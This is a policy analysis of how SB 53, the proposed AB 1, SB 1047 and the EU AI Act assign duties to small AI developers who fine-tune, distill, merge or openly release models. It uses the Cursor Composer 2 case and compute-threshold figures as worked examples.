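Frontier AI laws will probably have a smaller effect than the GDPR did. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a one-person app maker, while SB 53 covers only developers that can afford an enormous training run. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data for advertising, which many apps relied on for revenue, whereas having to publish a safety framework doesn't stop a company from selling its model.

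The privacy studies are a better guide to the effects of a capability test with no financial condition, because such a test could eventually cover as broad a range of small teams as the GDPR does.

### Whether uncertainty alone puts founders off

A startup below every threshold can still worry about regulation. In the EU, the Commission could designate its model as one with systemic risk. In California, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when AB 1 proposed a threshold ten times lower and a spending test in place of the revenue test. An investor who funds a company for two years can't assume that today's rules will last that long.

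If a startup with a $5 million budget sees a 5% chance of having to spend $1 million on compliance, the expected cost is $50,000, or 1% of its budget. That alone shouldn't deter investors. Worry about deterring investment makes more sense if the company might face something much worse than a $1 million bill, such as having to withdraw its only model. An open-weight developer can't fully withdraw a model it has already released.

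Founders and executives say they are worried. In July 2025, a month before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral still went on to sign the code of practice. In September it raised the 1.7 billion euros mentioned earlier, so the new duties didn't deter its investors. But Mistral is not a typical startup, because it is famous and has strong political support in Europe.

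Some companies have withheld models from Europe. Meta's 2024 license for its Llama 3.2 models denied EU companies and residents the right to use the versions that handle images. This is weak evidence about costs to small developers, because Meta is one of the richest companies, its complaints were largely about privacy law, and it acted before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Meta later refused to sign the code of practice, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several small European developers signed. Most of those small developers had trained their models with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so signing required little of them.

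There is no well-documented case of a startup leaving California because of SB 53, or cutting short a training run to stay under either threshold. Many Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which fits the facts much better than an attempt to avoid regulation, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and has asked for a lower threshold.

To detect avoidance, researchers could check whether unusually many models fall just below a regulatory threshold. Economists have found this pattern in France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees and unusually many firms have 49. The pattern would be hard to see in AI models because outside estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

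Incident reporting also provides little evidence about costs so far. Under SB 53, most events count as critical safety incidents only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident in the law's first year met that standard, and that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from voluntary reports. Companies may never have had to file a required report, so the duty has cost them very little so far. AB 1 would widen the definition, so its reporting costs could be higher than those seen so far under SB 53.

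## Who answers for a modified open model

A small developer can't work out its compliance costs until it knows whether the law treats it as the model's developer. This is easy to determine for a startup that trains its own model from scratch. But most startups download an open-weight model and train it further, so somebody else paid for most of the compute behind the resulting model. A law could hold the original developer, the startup, both, or neither responsible for the modified model.

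In March 2026, Cursor, which makes coding software, released a model called Composer 2. After users spotted references to Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on that model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access to K2.5 through an authorized commercial partnership.

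The resulting model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and a little behind GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor also built on K2.5, rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for a fraction of the price.

Cursor did far more training than a typical startup would. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had. For Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%. Training the earlier Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 took the same, Cursor added about 9 × 10^24 for Composer 2, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^25. K2.5 may well have taken more,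 which would raise both figures.

Most fine-tuning takes at most 1% of the compute used to train the original model, so a rule about which developers are covered has to deal with both a company like Cursor and a startup that makes small changes to a very large model.

### SB 1047 and the original developer

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left most responsibility with whoever trained the original model. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Otherwise it would have been a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

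The rule would have been very favorable to small developers who modify models, because nobody spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become responsible for a new covered model. The burden would have fallen on the company releasing the weights. Before an open release, it would have had to consider what strangers might turn the model into with up to $10 million of extra training, even though it had no way to stop them.

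The rule also had a gap because, as Pistillo and Villalobos read it, fine-tuning counted only if the original model was already covered. A company could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, added another 9 × 10^25, and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.8 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler's figures imply a late-2026 price of about $3 million per 10^25 FLOP, so the extra training would cost about $27 million. Most startups could not afford that, but a large company easily could.

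### The EU's one-third rule

EU law calls the company that must comply the "provider". Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

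The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of new data. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would therefore be harder on people who modify large models. The Commission expected that few modifications would initially reach the one-third threshold. Eight months later, Cursor's training for Composer 2 used about nine times that threshold.

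For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Cursor would have to document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the data it added, but not reconstruct how Moonshot trained K2.5. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, anyone whose modification passes the one-third threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of that much further training.

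A modified model can also enter the systemic-risk category when the original was outside it. If a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's total. Composer 2's estimated total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold, although neither Moonshot's share nor Cursor's would exceed it alone. On these figures, the Commission would presume that Composer 2 poses a systemic risk unless Cursor showed that the model wasn't among the most capable.

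If a startup doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model's training took, the Commission replaces the one-third threshold with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. Using that lower amount of compute costs only about $10,000. For Kimi K2, whose training compute can be estimated, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $300,000. Developers of open models can therefore help small modifiers a lot by publishing the number of training tokens.

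Startups also have to check whether the original developer has excluded its model from the EU market. If the developer has clearly done so, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider, even if the company did no training.

### Whose compute counts under SB 53

SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations but is less clear about whose operations count when one company modifies another's model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts operations from "the original training run" and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It also defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

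*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the bill passed, argues that only a company's own compute counts. On this reading, a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model has no duties unless its own training passes 10^26 operations. A commenter disagreed, asking why the original training run wouldn't count. If it did, the startup would inherit the original developer's compute total.

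Summaries of the law don't resolve this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the compute count as cumulative, and the Carnegie Endowment's summary likewise includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither discusses a case where different companies carried out different stages of training.

The reading that counts only a person's own compute seems stronger. If everyone's compute counted, the words about what the person "has used" would be almost pointless. Anyone who spent $50 fine-tuning a large enough open model and posted the result would also become a frontier developer, though the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers interpret New York's nearly identical law as exempting companies that only build on other people's models.

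A small startup that guesses wrong would face only the light duties of SB 53's lower tier. The question matters more to a company with over $500 million in revenue. Under the own-compute reading, such a company could avoid SB 53's safety framework by customizing another developer's model instead of training its own. *More on SB 53* predicts that this will become common and that California will then try to regulate those companies too.

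Mowshowitz says AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which could make the question urgent for smaller companies too. If the bill keeps SB 53's wording on modifications, Cursor's own compute for Composer 2, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall just under the threshold, while the total of 1.2 × 10^25 would exceed it. The legislature could settle this by adding one sentence specifying whose compute counts.

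### One startup under four rules

Suppose a startup takes an open-weight model that a large laboratory trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $600,000 to fine-tune it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same price per FLOP, the original training would cost about $60 million. The startup has added 1% to the model's training compute.

Under SB 1047, the laboratory would have answered for the startup's version. In the EU, the laboratory remains the provider because the startup used less than a third of the original compute. A third would be 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP and cost the startup about $20 million. Under SB 53, the startup has no duties if only its own compute counts, and the lighter duties if the laboratory's compute counts too. A pure capability test would give the startup full duties because its model can do what the laboratory's can.

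If the startup spends the same $600,000 on Kimi K2 instead, it does become a provider in the EU, because it has used two-thirds as much compute as the original training. This happens even though its model is probably much weaker than one based on the laboratory's model.

| Modification | SB 1047 | EU | SB 53, own compute | SB 53, everyone's compute | Pure capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
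| 2 × 10^24 FLOP added to a model at 2 × 10^26 | Original developer responsible | Original developer remains provider | No duties for startup | Lighter duties for startup | Full duties for startup |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP added to a model at 3 × 10^24 | Nobody covered | Startup is provider, for its changes only | No duties | No duties | Full duties if the model reaches the bar |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP added to a model at 3 × 10^24 | Nobody covered | Modifier is provider, with a presumption of systemic risk | No duties | No duties | Full duties if the model reaches the bar |

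The EU's rule measures how much the startup changed the model, while a capability test measures what the modified model can do. The EU's rule is more useful for assigning responsibility, since a startup that trained a model to answer plumbing questions didn't create its biology capabilities. But a small amount of training can sometimes make a large difference. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique called UL2R that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A short fine-tuning run can also remove an open model's safety training. Both changes would fall far below the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute.

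A capability test would cover both, but it would also cover thousands of harmless projects. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. If compliance cost $1 million a year, as in the earlier example, the startup would spend more on compliance than on fine-tuning. SB 1047's limited duty exemption wouldn't have helped much, because a model had to score lower than an exempt model on every benchmark to qualify, and people usually fine-tune a model to raise its score on something.

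A legislature could instead require anyone who modifies a model to test only for dangers their changes might have added, and let them rely on the original developer's results for the rest. This would be much cheaper, provided the original developer had published results detailed enough to use.

### Distilled and merged models

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, doesn't fit rules about modified models because the student may not contain any of the teacher's weights. A startup that trains a student from scratch this way is the developer of a new model. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. SB 53 counts compute used to modify an earlier model but doesn't mention teacher models.

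Some models combine distillation and fine-tuning, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Meta model that DeepSeek fine-tuned for perhaps less than $1,000. That fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold, so Meta would remain the provider under that test, even though the model's new reasoning ability came from DeepSeek. But the Commission calls its threshold only indicative, so it could still decide that DeepSeek had changed the model enough to become the provider.

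The Commission treats merging much more strictly than distillation. If a volunteer combines the weights of two open models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission counts the compute behind both. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP puts the merged model above the EU's threshold, even though merging takes almost no compute and the result may be little better than either original model. A startup that distills a model from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can stay below the threshold with a much stronger product.

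The volunteer may still escape the duties, because the merge used far less than a third of either parent's compute. But the Commission could also count one parent's training as part of the modification to the other, which would bring the modification to 100% of the original compute. The guidelines don't settle this, or whether a developer should count the same pre-training twice when both parents are fine-tuned versions of one base model.

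### What the proposed fixes would cost

Pistillo and Villalobos propose rule changes to address four ways of getting a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. They wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force, so their US proposals refer to its threshold of 10^26 operations. The proposals would work the same way under SB 53's threshold.

Their proposal for fine-tuning is to count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this from a scaling law known as Chinchilla. Loss varies by about 1% for unrelated reasons, so they want a drop of 2% before concluding that extra training has really improved the model. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, the required increase is:

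0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, or 14.4% more compute

They round this up to 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count, which would relieve most small developers. In the EU, where all fine-tuning by a model's developer already counts toward the 10^25 threshold, the same rule would loosen the law.

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that only large organizations could afford to exceed 15%, since a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million and 15% of that is $15 million. At the late-2026 price used here, the same 15% would cost about $4 million, which some startups could pay. They would also count fine-tuning done in several installments toward a single total. If that total includes work by different developers, a startup would need the full training history of any model it downloaded, and the people who modified it earlier might be anonymous.

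The proposal for distillation would affect small developers more. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to assume that reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 10. They apply this to distillation and to two similar techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which a new model learns partly from an already trained one. If regulators used the full tenfold figure, a student model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^25, and its developer would reach the EU's threshold after spending about $300,000.

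Distillation often saves less compute than a tenfold adjustment assumes. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. For a startup with that saving, a tenfold adjustment would overstate its compute fourfold. The same adjustment could also be far too low, since another model, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings.

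Another technique, model expansion, starts with a small trained model and adds parameters before training it further. By one estimate, this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. With the saved compute added back, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25, so a startup using this method couldn't tell whether it was above the EU's threshold until a regulator chose a figure for the saving.

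The table shows the least a developer could spend on its own training and still be covered. The fine-tuning figures are for an original model just below the threshold.

| Rule | Line at 10^26 FLOP | Line at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | $30 million | $3 million |
| Fine-tuning above 15% counts | $4 million | EU already counts it |
| Tenfold adjustment for distillation | $3 million | $300,000 |
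| Adjustment for model expansion | $7 million to $24 million | $700,000 to $2.4 million |

Their last proposal is to consider the compute a model uses to answer questions. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of it can replace about 99% of the training compute. The proposal would be especially difficult for open-weight developers to follow, because the people who download a model decide how long to run it, and the developer may never find out.

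### Responsibility after a release

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use its model, fix a problem and cut off a customer, but one that has published them can't do any of this with the copies other people run. If the law makes both companies responsible for later versions, the open developer has a duty it can't carry out.

*More on SB 53* raised this problem with California's transparency reports, which a developer must publish with each new model or "substantially modified version". It argued that the original developer might have to update its report whenever a stranger changed the model, and suggested a sentence ruling this out, but the legislature passed the law without it. The risk still seems modest, because the enacted text ties the report to a frontier developer deploying a model, and the original developer isn't deploying anything when a stranger posts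 a modified copy. Similarly, the developer has to report a critical safety incident only after discovering it.

In the EU, a developer that uploads a model to another company's website remains the provider. For a volunteer collaboration, the Commission normally treats the coordinator as the provider, but may sometimes treat the collaboration itself as the provider. Volunteers who build a model large enough for the rules to apply should therefore agree on a coordinator before they release it.

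Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should depend on what each developer knows and controls. His example is a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to collect users' ages. Volunteer projects such as some versions of Linux may have no user accounts, so lawmakers revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater adds that open-source projects need legal and technical experts to win such changes, which is a problem for small groups that can't afford them.

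The comparison with AI models has limits. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft can still ask for users' ages when Linux volunteers don't. But if a developer publishes a model that gives real help with biological weapons, no downstream company can reliably stop people from using it.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU exempts developers of open models from most of its basic documentation duties to encourage research and innovation, and because publishing a model already makes much of the required information public. The copyright duties remain because publishing weights doesn't reveal the training data or show whether the developer respected copyright.

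The conditions exclude many models that people call open source. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a company passes a set number of users. Meta's main Llama licences set that limit at 700 million monthly users, so they don't qualify. A licence can still qualify if it restricts especially dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

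The developer also can't charge for the model, require users to buy support, or offer it only on a website that shows advertisements. It can still sell optional support or a premium version, so a startup can build a business around a free model. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access normally counts as charging, but sales between microenterprises don't.

The exemption doesn't pass automatically to modified versions. Open licences can let a company sell its own version under closed terms. If that company has passed the one-third threshold, it becomes a provider with the full documentation duties for its changes. To use the exemption for Composer 2, Cursor would have to publish the model's weights and meet the other conditions.

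The exemption doesn't apply at all to systemic-risk models. It is justified by the transparency that openness provides, but a developer can be transparent about a model without testing it for dangerous abilities or reducing the danger. A startup that releases an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have the same duties as a closed competitor, unless it persuaded the Commission that its model wasn't advanced enough to count as a systemic-risk model. One of those duties is to protect the model against theft, which could matter before release but makes little sense once the weights are public.

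### Whether open releases should be exempt

Slater describes a letter defending open-weight AI that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed in the summer of 2026. The signers argued that open models widen access, strengthen competition and contribute to security, and they asked for targeted rules instead of broad restrictions. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the success of open models because it sells the chips that people use to run them.

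There are good reasons to exempt small open developers from many duties. Outsiders can inspect and test an open model without asking permission. Users can run it on their own machines, keep their data private and continue using it if the developer stops supporting it. Volunteer groups have no revenue to pay for compliance. A duty to control later versions made by others would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

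The case for exempting the most capable open models is much weaker. Their release can't be undone, and people can remove whatever safeguards the developer added. An exemption above 10^25 FLOP would also mainly help companies like Meta and Nvidia, since volunteers usually can't afford to train such models. Slater himself opposes a blanket exemption.

His test of knowledge and control suggests a reasonable way to divide responsibility. Before release, an open developer has complete control of the weights and can test the model, including by fine-tuning it to see how dangerous a stranger could make it. After release, the developer can't monitor every copy. A law could therefore require these tests for models above a compute threshold without requiring developers to track later versions. Anyone who made large changes to a released model would answer for them.

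The tests would still be expensive for a company like Moonshot or Arcee AI if its next open model crossed the threshold. The company might also have to delay the release while waiting for outside specialists, and a competitor could publish a similar model first.
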